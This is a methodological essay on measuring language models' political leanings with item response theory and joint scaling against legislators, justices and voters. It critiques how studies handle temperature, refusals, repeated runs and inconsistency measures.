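Most studies force the model to choose a side. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test, and required a single number standing for "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". With no middle option, the recorded answer shows which way a model leans when forced to choose, even if it would normally describe both sides. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow slice of everyday use, and the company built an open-ended evaluation instead.

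The list of options can change a model's answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a question about how important family is. A model might give "very important" a probability of 84% when "not at all important" is on the list, but only 75% when that option is removed, even though the removed option had received hardly any probability.

Analysts can also change an answer when they simplify it. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses two schemes to convert graded answers to yes, neutral or no. On a question about how often members of Congress change their votes because of a campaign donation, "rarely" becomes a no under one scheme and a yes under the other. In a scaling model, switching schemes amounts to moving the item's cutpoint. This does little harm if the analyst uses the same scheme for every respondent and re-estimates the item, but much more if the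 cutpoint comes from an earlier study that used the other scheme.

Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use, but they have to be scored. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had models write up to 50 words on each issue. Three other language models, which weren't told which model had written the text, rated its stance on a five-point scale, and the median rating was used as the model's score on that issue. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used two language models as judges. They agreed on 93.9% of answers, and their scores correlated at 0.92. Agreement with a human coder was lower, at 0.74. Judges with the same bias will agree with each other, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error that shifts every position the same way.

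### Temperature and repetition

For each next word, a language model computes a probability for every candidate, and software then picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls the pick. At a temperature of 1, the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier words, and at 0 the software always takes the likeliest. With two possible answers, the effect on the log-odds (the logarithm of one probability divided by the other) is simple:

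log-odds at temperature T = (log-odds at temperature 1) / T.

Lowering the sampling temperature can move a model's estimated position away from the centre without any change to the prompt. Suppose that every item has a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of magnitude 2, and that a model gives the left-wing answer to each with probability 0.7 at a temperature of 1. Under the logistic model, its position is −½ ln(0.7/0.3) = −0.42, with negative numbers on the left. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability rises to 0.84 and the position doubles to −0.85. At a temperature of 0, every answer is left-wing and no finite position fits best. The doubling is exact only when the model answers immediately with a single word or number, since a model that reasons first also varies in its reasoning.

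At any temperature above 0, a single run is a random draw, so many researchers repeat the questions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* averages four runs. If a model picks one of two answers to an item 70% of the time, the standard error of its average is 0.23 over four runs and 0.08 over 30. Repetition makes each entry more precise, but it doesn't add items, so it can't correct for a narrow questionnaire.

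### The most frequent answer or its probability

After several runs, the analyst can enter either the most frequent answer or the share of runs that produced each answer. *What Societies Are Polarized About* used the most frequent answer, asking each persona every question three times and keeping any answer that came up at least twice. At a temperature of 0, this makes little difference, and 98% of the persona–question pairs had such an answer. At a temperature of 1, it exaggerates the model's leaning. The model that gives the left-wing answer with probability 0.7 has a left-wing majority in three runs 78% of the time, which would place it at about −0.64 instead of −0.42. With more runs, the majority is left-wing on almost every item and the estimate keeps moving further left, whereas the share of left-wing answers settles down.

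Some systems output the probability of each answer, so researchers don't need to ask the same question repeatedly. Contreras ran each item 30 times at a temperature of 1. For the seven models that also output probabilities, the average answer correlated at 0.999 with the score computed from those probabilities.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show how to put probabilities and yes/no answers into the same IRT model. They built their method for exams, where q is the probability a model gives to the correct answer, or simply 1 or 0 if only the result is known. If μ is the probability that the two-parameter model predicts, each entry contributes

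−[q ln μ + (1 − q) ln(1 − μ)],

and the method looks for the positions and item properties that make the total as small as possible. For yes/no answers this is the ordinary likelihood. For a fraction it isn't a true likelihood, because the model doesn't specify how fractions vary around their average. It still works, since the best position for a respondent satisfies

Σ β(q − μ) = 0.

The predicted and observed answers must match on average, with more weight on items of high discrimination. The equation only requires a fraction and a yes/no answer to have the same expected value.

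When that holds, fractions carry more information than yes/no answers. In simulations with 100 yes/no respondents, adding 50 respondents with probabilities improved the estimates of item properties slightly more than adding another 100 yes/no respondents did. But adding a few yes/no respondents to a sample with probabilities made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gives noisy and precise entries equal weight.

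Takayama and Shimizu also applied the method to a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Twenty-two models had both answer probabilities from one public leaderboard and right/wrong results from another. Ability estimates based on the right/wrong results tended to be higher. When they replaced each model's probabilities with its top answer, average accuracy came much closer to that on the other leaderboard, which suggests that much of the gap comes from treating the most probable answer as certain. The two leaderboards also used different prompts, which may explain some of the rest.

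Most of this also applies to political items. The equations don't depend on an answer being correct, so q can be the probability of agreeing with a statement. But the method requires positive discrimination, so an analyst would have to reverse the scoring of items that appeal to the left or drop that restriction. The gain in precision should still hold, because a fraction can't vary more than a yes/no answer with the same average.

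The equal-average assumption is harder to defend. As Takayama and Shimizu point out, the probability of an immediate answer needn't equal the chance that a model reaches that answer after reasoning. On political questions, a model may also decline to answer. Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1, which discards the probability of declining. A model that would refuse nine times out of ten can then appear to answer every time and strongly favor one option.

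A probability also measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not how strongly it agrees. And it isn't quite comparable with a person's survey answer, because someone who would agree with an item 70% of the time still enters the matrix as a single yes or no. If the analyst enters a model's most frequent answers alongside people's single answers, the model will look more extreme than a person with the same probabilities.

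### What counts as one respondent

Each row of the data should include at least the model's version number. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped moving towards liberal users on abortion but still moved towards conservative ones. Its average position stayed flat. The row should also specify whether the researcher tested the model itself or a product built on it, since a company may add its own instructions and filters to the product.

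The prompt is harder to deal with. Kabir tested two models under nine conditions, combining three roles (none, liberal and conservative) with three kinds of accompanying argument (none, liberal and conservative). Treating each combination as a respondent gives 18 rows and shows how much each model's position changes with the prompt, which is lost if the conditions are averaged into one row per model. Each of the 18 rows fits the definition of a respondent as a model under a stated prompt, but they come from only two models, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be far too confident about the items.

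Repeated runs raise the same issue. Contreras entered 15 runs of each of 25 models as separate rows but gave each row a weight of 1/15, so that the models counted as 25 respondents rather than 375. Takayama and Shimizu also stress that asking a model again may reduce noise but doesn't create a new respondent.

Sibling versions are somewhere in between, because their shared training can push their answers in the same direction, much as party discipline does with legislators. By a standard formula from survey sampling, *n* respondents in families of *m*, whose answers correlate at ρ within a family, are equivalent to roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent respondents. Forty models from eight companies, five from each, with a correlation of 0.8, are equivalent to between nine and ten. In this example, standard errors for item properties that ignore the correlation are about half as large as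 they should be. The 43 models that Aldahoul and colleagues scaled may similarly be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

Related models resemble each other in real data. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated ability against average score on the knowledge test, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. Contreras removed one developer's models at a time and re-estimated the five traits behind the answers. Most of the traits remained, but one for verbosity changed substantially without OpenAI's four models. This check is easy to run and would work equally well for political maps.

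Keeping only one model per company wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave a workplace psychology survey to 37 models from all the major families and found that their answers varied little and were similar across models. It is also unclear what population such a sample represents. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that even defining a population of language models is difficult.

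### When the model declines to answer

How often models refuse depends heavily on the task. In Contreras's study, which asked about the models' own habits in a rigid format, no model refused more than 0.1% of the time. In Timoneda's study, simulated users chatted with the models about abortion and then asked whether it should be legal. GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, and the other five systems refused 76% to 100% of the time. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either, so these figures include many long, polite replies that a search for phrases like "I can't help" would miss.

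Suppose a language model receives 40 yes/no items, again with cutpoints at 0 and discriminations of magnitude 2. It takes the left-wing side on nine, takes the right-wing side on one, and declines the other 30. Its position depends on what the analyst does with those 30:

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Estimated position |
|---|---|
| Enter them as 0.5, the midpoint | −0.20 |
| Drop them as missing | −1.10 |
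| Assume all would have been left-wing | −1.83 |
| Assume all would have been right-wing | +0.62 |
| Assume left-wing answers were three times as likely to get through | −0.55 |

With midpoint scoring, this model is close to the centre. If the analyst drops the refusals instead, it is as far left as a respondent who answers all 40 items and takes the left-wing side on 36.

Scoring refusals at the midpoint also gives false precision. The usual formula yields a standard error of 0.53 when the refusals are treated as missing and 0.16 when they are scored as halfway answers, because it then counts 30 refusals as 30 pieces of evidence for moderation. Midpoint scoring can be justified when the aim is to describe the text that users see, because a reply that sets out both sides reads as balanced. But it can give different behaviors the same score. Timoneda points out that a system that refuses everyone,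 one that always gives a balanced view, and one that agrees with whoever is asking can all average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Timoneda's results for the Chinese model DeepSeek show that scoring refusals at 5 can hide how much a model's answers depend on the user's identity. When DeepSeek took a position on abortion, its average ranged from 0.09 for strongly conservative users, close to a complete ban, to 8.21 for users at the liberal end. The answer rose by 1.53 points with each step towards the liberal end. When Timoneda included the refusals as 5s, the change per step fell to 0.36, and DeepSeek looked moderate.

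Dropping refusals is the most common alternative. *Framing the Narrative* first retries a refused prompt up to five times and drops it only if every attempt fails. Retrying reduces missing data but overrepresents the occasions when the model answers. If a model refuses each attempt independently with 80% probability, it has a 74% chance of answering at least once in six attempts. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) instead removes any survey question that at least one model refused completely. The removed questions included the one where people place themselves on the left–right scale, which is the closest to what a political map measures.

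IRT copes well with some missing answers. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated tests in which models skipped items of unequal difficulty. Simple averages gave misleading results, but IRT recovered the true abilities because it accounts for which items each model answered. IRT can't correct for a model that declines an item because of the answer it would have given. Dropping refusals is safe only if the chance of refusing doesn't depend on the missing answer, once the model's position and the item are known.

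There are good reasons to doubt this. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found 790 refusals across 14 topics, 84% of them from three models. Every model with more than one refusal declined the "con" side more often than the "pro" side. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku refused to give percentages for Kamala Harris but gave them for Donald Trump. Refusals can also follow company policy. Anthropic has listed avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues among its models' traits, which would make refusals more common on the items that best separate left from right.

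### Modelling refusals

Political scientists faced this problem with abstentions. Rosas and Shomer (2008) noted in *Models of Nonresponse in Legislative Politics* that both NOMINATE and the standard IRT model assume that the process behind abstentions can be ignored. They extended the IRT model to estimate abstention and voting together, so that an abstention can be evidence about a legislator's position.

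The last row of the table is a simple version of this idea. Suppose the model would take the left-wing side on 30 of the 40 items if it always answered, which corresponds to a position of −0.55, but expresses only 30% of its left-wing answers and 10% of its right-wing ones. This produces the observed nine left-wing answers and one right-wing answer. A model that would take the left-wing side on 36 items, and expresses 25% of its answers on either side, produces the same record, but its position is −1.10. The analyst can't tell from the answers alone which case is true, and so needs an assumption or other data. Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015) reach a similar conclusion for legislatures in *No News Is News*. They advise choosing a model of nonresponse on theoretical grounds, because measures of fit can't settle the choice.

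It may not make sense to ask what a language model's missing answer would have been. A legislator who skips a vote usually has a view on the bill, whereas a model's refusal may be the only answer its training produces under that prompt. A researcher can force a choice with a stricter prompt, but the model under that prompt is a different respondent.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied IRT to language models' refusals and answers on a 105-item test. They first estimated each model's tendency to avoid the questions, then its ideological lean from the open-ended answers it did give. To mark out the ideological scale, they fine-tuned (further trained) models from two families to represent liberal and conservative views. These models serve as reference points, much as Kennedy and Helms do in scaling the Senate, but the views they represent depend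 on the training text the researchers chose.

Wachter and colleagues found that ordinary models often avoided ideological questions, and they argue that this casts doubt on earlier claims of partisan bias. It does undermine claims that rest on forced choices or on treating avoidance as an opinion. But a model that often avoids questions can still lean strongly in the answers it gives, as DeepSeek's replies on abortion show. Separating the two stages makes avoidance visible but doesn't by itself correct the estimated lean, because the second stage still uses only the answers given. Correcting it would require a link between avoidance and the missing answers, as in the example above.

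Kabir scaled two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, with IDEAL, the Bayesian method of Clinton and colleagues. The study coded liberal answers as 1, conservative answers as 0, and refusals as null. Under conservative instructions, Gemma usually answered, while Llama often refused, especially on contentious social issues. Estimated positions varied most under conservative instructions or arguments.

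Kabir writes that the method can model Llama's selective refusals, but the likelihood given in the paper covers only the two answers, so a refusal is missing data. The conservative version of Llama is placed using fewer and less contentious items, and its distance from the conservative version of Gemma therefore partly reflects which questions each one answered. *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, a short note on the same scaling model, reports a correlation of 0.98 with DW-NOMINATE on the main axis. That is good evidence that the program recovers legislators' positions, but it doesn't test how the program handles a model that refuses selectively.

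When no model of refusals is convincing, an analyst can report how much the result depends on how refusals are handled. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, compares 48 ways to process the data, including dropping refusals and replacing them with each item's most common answer. This check is limited because the replacement assumes that a model that refused would otherwise have given the most common answer.

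Timoneda also calculated bounds on the effect of a user's identity. One method, from the economist David Lee, assumes that identity changes a system's willingness to answer in only one direction. It removes the surplus answers from the group that received more of them, first from one end of the scale and then from the other, to find the smallest and largest possible effects. Most systems still moved towards the user under this test, except Claude on abortion and Grok on Catalan independence. Timoneda then replaced every refusal with whichever extreme answer would most weaken the effect. On abortion, only GPT-5.5 still moved towards the user. In the table above, the same worst-case reasoning gives a range from −1.83 to +0.62, so the model could be on either side of the centre.

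In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi map the range of political views that a model will endorse, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse, instead of reducing the model to a single point. A refusal therefore marks a boundary and doesn't need a place on the left–right scale.

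## Scaling models together with legislators, judges and voters

A response matrix that contains only language models shows how they differ from one another, but not whether any of them answers like a Democrat or a Republican. To find that out, researchers use *joint scaling*, which puts models and people in the same matrix and estimates all their positions together. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with legislators, judges and voters. In the 2026 version of their study, 43 models voted on bills, decided court cases and answered a voter survey, each time prompted to pretend to belong to the corresponding group.

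| People on the map | Items | Role in the prompt | Scaling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 bills | Member of the House | W-NOMINATE, two axes |
| Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases | Supreme Court justice | IRT, one axis, with Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg as anchors |
| 60,000 voters | 46 survey questions on policy | US voter | First principal component |

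W-NOMINATE is a version of NOMINATE that gives each legislator one fixed position. Scalia and Ginsburg anchor the Court's axis, as Helms and Kennedy anchor the Senate's, because Scalia was among the most conservative justices of the period and Ginsburg among the most liberal. The survey is the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic poll, and the first principal component accounts for 32% of the variance in its answers. PCA understates how well one axis fits yes/no data, but a voter's position on this axis still doesn't explain many of their views on particular issues.

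### Where the models landed

When scaled with members of Congress, the models fall between the two parties on the main axis. When scaled with judges, they are to the left of the Court's moderate conservatives. When scaled with voters, every model is on the Democratic side.

These results can all be true of a model whose views never change, because each map's scale depends on the people it includes. On a hypothetical common scale, the average Democrat in Congress might be at −2 and the average Republican at 2, while the average strong Democrat among voters is at −0.8 and the average strong Republican at 0.8. A model at −1 would look moderate on a map of Congress, where it falls between the party averages, and very liberal on a map of voters, where it falls to the left of the average strong Democrat.

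However, the order of the models also differs between maps, which a change of scale can't explain. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal on the survey questions. It may behave differently as a legislator than as a voter, or the bills may cover topics on which it is more conservative. Missing answers could also be the cause. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the survey prompt, GLM 5 Turbo gave usable answers to only 19% of the items, and when they removed the role, it gave none. A position estimated from so few answers is very imprecise. The reversal is therefore poor evidence about the effect of roles, but anyone who had seen only one of the two maps would have misjudged the model.

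### Strong views that cancel out

A respondent in the middle of a map may have moderate views on everything, no real views, or strong views that offset each other. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research that found the last pattern in most American voters, and they argue that many language models share it.

To check, they scaled each issue separately. They fitted an axis to the voters' answers on that issue, placed the models on it, and set the average strong Democrat to 0 and the average strong Republican to 1. A score below 0 is further left than a typical strong Democrat, and a score above 1 is further right than a typical strong Republican. These are the results for five models on seven of the eight issues:

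| | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Grok 4 | DeepSeek Chat V3.2 | GLM 5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.90 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 1.26 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.26 | −0.41 |
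| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 1.11 | −0.61 |
| Spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −1.23 |

GPT-4o is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue. Grok 4 is too on abortion and health care, but it answers like a strong Republican on guns. Only ten of the 39 models with issue scores have offsetting extremes, meaning they are to the right of the average strong Republican on at least one issue and to the left of the average strong Democrat on another. Most of the disagreement is on guns, immigration, abortion and policing. On government spending, all 39 models are to the left of the median voter.

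These scores are coarse because each issue has only four to eight questions. On health care, 32 of the 39 models have identical scores. On immigration, which has four questions, most models score 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94, so changing one answer apparently moves a model about half the distance between a strong Democrat and a strong Republican.

The 2024 edition of the survey uses different questions, so it can show which of the 2022 findings hold up. Claude 4.6 Sonnet still scored as conservative on guns, with 0.99 on a 2024 scale that combines guns and policing. But its immigration score fell from 0.50 to −0.04, and its abortion score fell from 0.70, which is fairly conservative, to −0.21, which is to the left of strong Democrats.

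### Inconsistency and average position

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured each respondent's ideological inconsistency. They coded conservative answers as +1 and liberal answers as −1, then took the variance of the respondent's answers. The median voter scored 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61, and the 43 models averaged 0.60. The researchers concluded that models answer surveys about as consistently as strong partisans.

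The trouble is that this variance contains no information beyond the average. Every answer is +1 or −1, so every squared answer is 1, and

variance = 1 − mean².

If a share *p* of a respondent's answers is conservative, the mean is 2*p* − 1 and the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*). A respondent with 20% conservative answers always has a variance of 0.64, regardless of which questions they answered conservatively. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers are on one side. The comparison with strong partisans therefore adds little to the map of voters, which had already shown that the models' answers are about as one-sided as those of strong partisans.

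High variance doesn't indicate incoherence either. In the earlier example of two bills on the minimum wage, a moderate accepts the small rise and rejects the large one. These answers, one liberal and one conservative, have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the highest possible. Someone who wants to ban both guns and abortion gets the same mean and variance. The measure was introduced to distinguish consistently moderate views from strong views that cancel out, but it can't do so.

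A second measure comes from an IRT model fitted to the same 46 questions. It uses the inverse of the standard error of each position, so a more precise position counts as less consistent. Aldahoul and colleagues invert the standard error because the questions are most informative in the middle of the axis. But under the two-parameter logistic model, two people who answer the same questions get the same position and standard error whenever the discriminations of their yes answers have the same sum. This is true even if one person's answers fit the axis perfectly and the other's seem random. So this measure, too, mostly reflects a person's position on the axis.

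The same problem affects a comparison between *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, and versions trained further to follow instructions. Aldahoul and colleagues tested three such pairs on the survey. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and variances they published.

| | Conservative answers, base | Variance, base | Conservative answers, instruction-tuned | Variance, instruction-tuned |
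|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 0.97 | 9 of 42 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 0.77 | 8 of 46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 1.00 | 9 of 46 | 0.63 |

The researchers present this result as exploratory evidence that instruction tuning makes models more consistent. It is equally good evidence that instruction tuning moves models to the left, since lower variance here just means fewer conservative answers. Qwen's base model gave about as many conservative answers as liberal ones, as would a model that ignored the questions, so instruction tuning may have taught it to respond to the questions at all.

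Looking at which questions each model answers conservatively would help to separate these explanations. Suppose two models each give nine conservative answers, one on the nine questions where even Democrats often take the conservative side and the other on questions where hardly any Democrat does. Both sets of answers have the same variance, but the second model's answers are much less probable at its estimated position. An analyst can calculate that probability from the fitted IRT model, and it would measure inconsistency better than either of the two measures in the study.

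### Erratic answers in the middle of the map

A respondent who answers at random also lands near the centre. Suppose the 1,221 bills all have a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of magnitude 2, and yes is the left-wing vote on half of them. Someone who tosses a coin takes the left-wing side about half the time, so their estimated position is close to 0. With so many bills, the usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.03, and the map would show them as a precisely located moderate.

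The scaling gave a position even to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model whose answers were close to random. In a check for an earlier version of the study, Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Llama 3.2 1B scored −0.10 on bills and −0.01 on the 2022 survey questions, so its answers followed the order of the options. Most larger models did far better. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.78 on bills and 0.97 on the survey. The researchers later left Llama 3.2 1B out of the issue-by-issue results, along with three other models that refused too often, were unstable or were sensitive to option order.

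Models can also answer consistently and still fit the axis badly. On court cases, nearly all the models gave much the same answers in either order. But when Aldahoul and colleagues coded each decision by whether it matched the Republican or the Democratic bloc, the models' median variance was 0.99, which by the formula above is a split of about 55 to 45 between the blocs. In the earlier version, which used 59 cases, the models often disagreed with both blocs on cases that the justices had decided unanimously. Such a model decides cases on grounds that have little to do with what divides the justices, but a one-axis map can only place it between the blocs, where it looks like a judicial moderate.

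The models' median variance on bills was 0.66, which corresponds to 79% of votes on one side. Aldahoul and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as split roughly evenly between the parties on both bills and cases. The bill figure could depend heavily on how the coding treats bills that majorities of both parties supported, since a yes vote on those matches both parties. The figures for people are based on how often each person voted with their own party, which is a slightly different measure. They were 0.19 for legislators and 0.30 for justices, corresponding to voting with their party about 95% and 92% of the time.

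The researchers suggest that the models' votes on bills and cases scatter because the text rarely makes the ideological direction obvious. That seems right, and it weakens the finding that models are moderate when scaled with members of Congress. Members know who wrote a bill and how their leaders want them to vote, while the model has only a short description. Some of its apparent moderation may come from a lack of information, which an experimenter could test by adding the sponsors' names and parties to the prompt.

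### The second axis in Congress

The study is inconsistent about what the second axis of its map of Congress means. The earlier version interpreted it as civil rights and social justice. Under that interpretation, the median model was more liberal on civil rights than 86% of Democrats in Congress, even though the models looked moderate on the main axis.

The label comes from the period between about 1950 and 1980, when, as Bailey (2021) explains in *Bridge Ideal Points*, the second NOMINATE axis reflected divisions over race. Congressional politics then became nearly one-dimensional, and the second axis became much less useful. It places the Republican John McCain to the left of Barack Obama, which is not a plausible description of their views on civil rights. The members in the 2026 version served from 2007 onwards, so a model's low score on this axis is also weak evidence of its views on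 civil rights.

The second axis may partly separate the models from the legislators. Scaling methods fit whatever patterns of disagreement are in the matrix, so if the 43 models share a habit that few legislators have, such as supporting any bill whose description sounds reasonable, that habit can become part of an axis. Reading the bills with the highest discrimination on the second axis would show whether they concern civil rights. Fitting the map to the legislators alone would show whether the axis still appears without the models.

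### What links two groups on one scale

Political scientists ran into similar difficulties when they tried to place citizens and politicians on one scale. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013) set out the problem in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, a draft paper about whether legislators' positions are close to those of their voters. Measuring closeness requires a common scale, and a strong correlation between the two sets of positions isn't enough. If every legislator were exactly two units to the right of their constituents, the correlation would be perfect but nobody would be well represented.

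Suppose the two groups answer entirely different items. The log-likelihood of the whole matrix is then the sum of two parts,

log-likelihood = (legislators' part) + (voters' part),

and no quantity appears in both. Because the origin and unit of each scale are arbitrary, an analyst can give the voters new positions θ* on any other scale, where θ = δ₁ + δ₂θ*, and adjust the voters' items to compensate. The analyst could move every voter ten units to the right of Congress without making the fit any worse. To pin down δ₁ and δ₂, the groups need shared items or shared respondents.

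Aldahoul and colleagues have models vote on the same bills as legislators. These shared items can place both groups on one scale only if each bill has the same discrimination and difficulty for both. Lewis and Tausanovitch doubt that this holds even between legislators and survey respondents. Survey respondents make quick judgements with little at stake, while legislators have expert staff and hear from lobbyists. A bill that looks like environmental policy may really be about which districts get energy money. Lewis and Tausanovitch quote the political scientist Stephen Jessee, who describes survey respondents in such studies as "guest senators" who stop by to vote on a few bills. The description also fits a language model that votes from a two-sentence summary.

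The assumption that shared items work identically for legislators and the public failed statistical tests in two data sets that joined the groups. Imposing it also worsened the fit more than large shifts in the groups' relative positions would have, so anyone who accepts the assumption should also accept a wide range of possible distances between the groups. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, likewise warns that the standard method can produce badly wrong estimates and that its results may depend on modelling and data choices.

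#### The larger group shapes the axis

The log-likelihood adds up everyone's answers, so the group with more answers has more influence on the items' properties, and therefore on what the axis measures. In the voter data, the models are 43 of about 60,000 rows, so the voters effectively determine the axis. If all 435 House members vote on a bill, 43 models would supply about 9% of the answers. If all nine justices vote on a court case, the models would supply about 83%, assuming all 43 answer and count equally.

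Suppose the justices split 6–3 on one set of Court cases, and all 43 models side with the majority. On another set, about court procedure, the justices are unanimous, but 22 models agree with them and the same 21 always disagree. In the combined matrix, each case in the first set divides the respondents 49 to 3, and each procedural case divides them 31 to 21. Each procedural case therefore has more than four times as much variance, so an analysis like PCA would build its first axis around the procedural cases. That axis would describe a disagreement among language models and put all nine justices in the same place.

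Anchors wouldn't prevent this. Fixing Scalia and Ginsburg sets the origin, unit and direction of the axis, but the cases that separate everyone else still determine most of what it measures. If Scalia and Ginsburg barely differed on that dimension, the scale would stretch the small difference between them. The remedy is to estimate the item parameters from the justices alone and then place the models on the resulting axis, which is projection rather than joint scaling. This would also show whether the models stay to the left of the moderate conservatives when the axis comes only from the Court.

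#### Bridges between institutions

Other researchers have built links from real political behaviour. Bailey (2007), in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions*, placed presidents, members of Congress and justices on one scale using positions that people took on another institution's decisions. *The Ideologies of Supreme Court Justices and Presidents* (The Monkey Cage, 2010) gives two examples: Barack Obama's criticism of the Court's ruling on campaign spending in Citizens United, and Justice Clarence Thomas's statement that Roe v. Wade, decided long before he joined the Court, was wrongly decided.

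The 2021 release of Bailey's data contains 42,415 observations of members of Congress taking positions on court cases, 681 of presidents doing so, and 2,380 of justices commenting on earlier cases. Bailey also uses known relationships between items. For example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended the 1964 act, so the 1991 act's cutpoint must be further left.

These links can change the historical picture. One widely used set of scores for justices assumes that each year's cases are drawn from a similar range. By those scores, the Court reached a conservative peak in the early 1970s, around the time it legalised abortion. Bailey's bridges indicate that the justices had moved somewhat to the right but were still fairly liberal, and that the cases before them were unusually liberal.

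Survey researchers can use ratings of familiar politicians to link respondents in different countries. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* placed 11,245 people from eighteen Latin American countries on one scale, partly through their ratings of leaders known across the region, such as Fidel Castro, Hugo Chávez and Barack Obama. The link is valid only to the extent that people in different countries see each leader the same way.

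The same 43 language models answered the bills, the cases and the survey, so they could serve as bridges between the maps if each model kept its position in every role. Two models would then be enough to work out δ₁ and δ₂ between any two maps, and the other 41 would provide a test. GLM 5 Turbo would fail it, because it is one of the most conservative models on one map and one of the most liberal on another, and no stretching or shifting can reconcile the two positions. Without a bridge between two maps, the distance between a model and a senator on one can't be compared with the distance between that model and a voter on the other.

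### Positions under an assigned role

Aldahoul and colleagues answer much of this by describing the positions as "role-conditioned behavioral regularities", which they expect to change with the prompt, the role and the training. On this view, a model doesn't contradict itself if it votes one way as a legislator and answers another way as a voter. They also consider this dependence an important finding, because it lets a developer shift a product's politics through training data or default instructions.

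Within a role, the answers are fairly stable. The researchers reworded the voter prompt in three ways and compared the answers with the originals using Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss'. The average kappa was 0.67 when refusals counted as a separate answer and 0.75 for items with a clear answer both times. Suppose a model gives the conservative answer to a fifth of the questions under both wordings. Its two sets of answers would match on 68% of items by chance, and a kappa of 0.75 would mean they match on 92%. About four of 46 answers would then change, which would barely affect the overall position but could greatly change a score on immigration.

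Scores varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored 0.96 with refusals included, and Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 0.39. Changing the role had a larger effect than rewording the prompt. When the researchers asked the systems to answer as language models instead of voters, average agreement fell to 0.53, and only 74% of items still had a usable answer.

It is sensible to interpret the three maps as showing positions that depend on the role a model is asked to play, and under this interpretation they don't contradict each other. This doesn't fix the problem of models whose answers follow the order of the options, or of an inconsistency measure that gives the same information as the average. It also means the results apply to fewer real uses, since few people ask a chatbot to answer as a member of the House.

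### From the survey to real conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the differences appear in ordinary use. They took 1,019 political conversations that people in the United States had held with older versions of ChatGPT, put the users' questions to five other models, and had three language models rate each reply as conservative, liberal or neutral. All three language models gave valid ratings for 883 conversations.

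| | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT replies | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |

Every model leaned left, but most replies were neutral, so a forced-choice survey makes the models look more opinionated than their users would find them. Grok is the clearest case of offsetting answers, leaning conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. Its net lean is nearly the same as ChatGPT's, although it took a side in a third of its replies and ChatGPT did so in less than a fifth.

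The judges' ratings are not very reliable, since agreement between pairs of judges averaged only 0.38 on Cohen's kappa. The judges also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which made three of the six systems compared, although the study says the judges came from other laboratories. The finding of a broad leftward lean probably holds despite these problems, but the order of models with similar scores may be wrong.

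The last experiment tested whether models influence people. The researchers used the issue-level positions to choose a conservative and a liberal set of models for each of four topics: guns, immigration, policing and taxes. For guns, the conservative set included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal set included GPT-4o. Each of 1,523 participants considered one proposal on each topic, usually after a three-minute conversation with a model. The researchers told some models to argue their side and others only to stay on topic.

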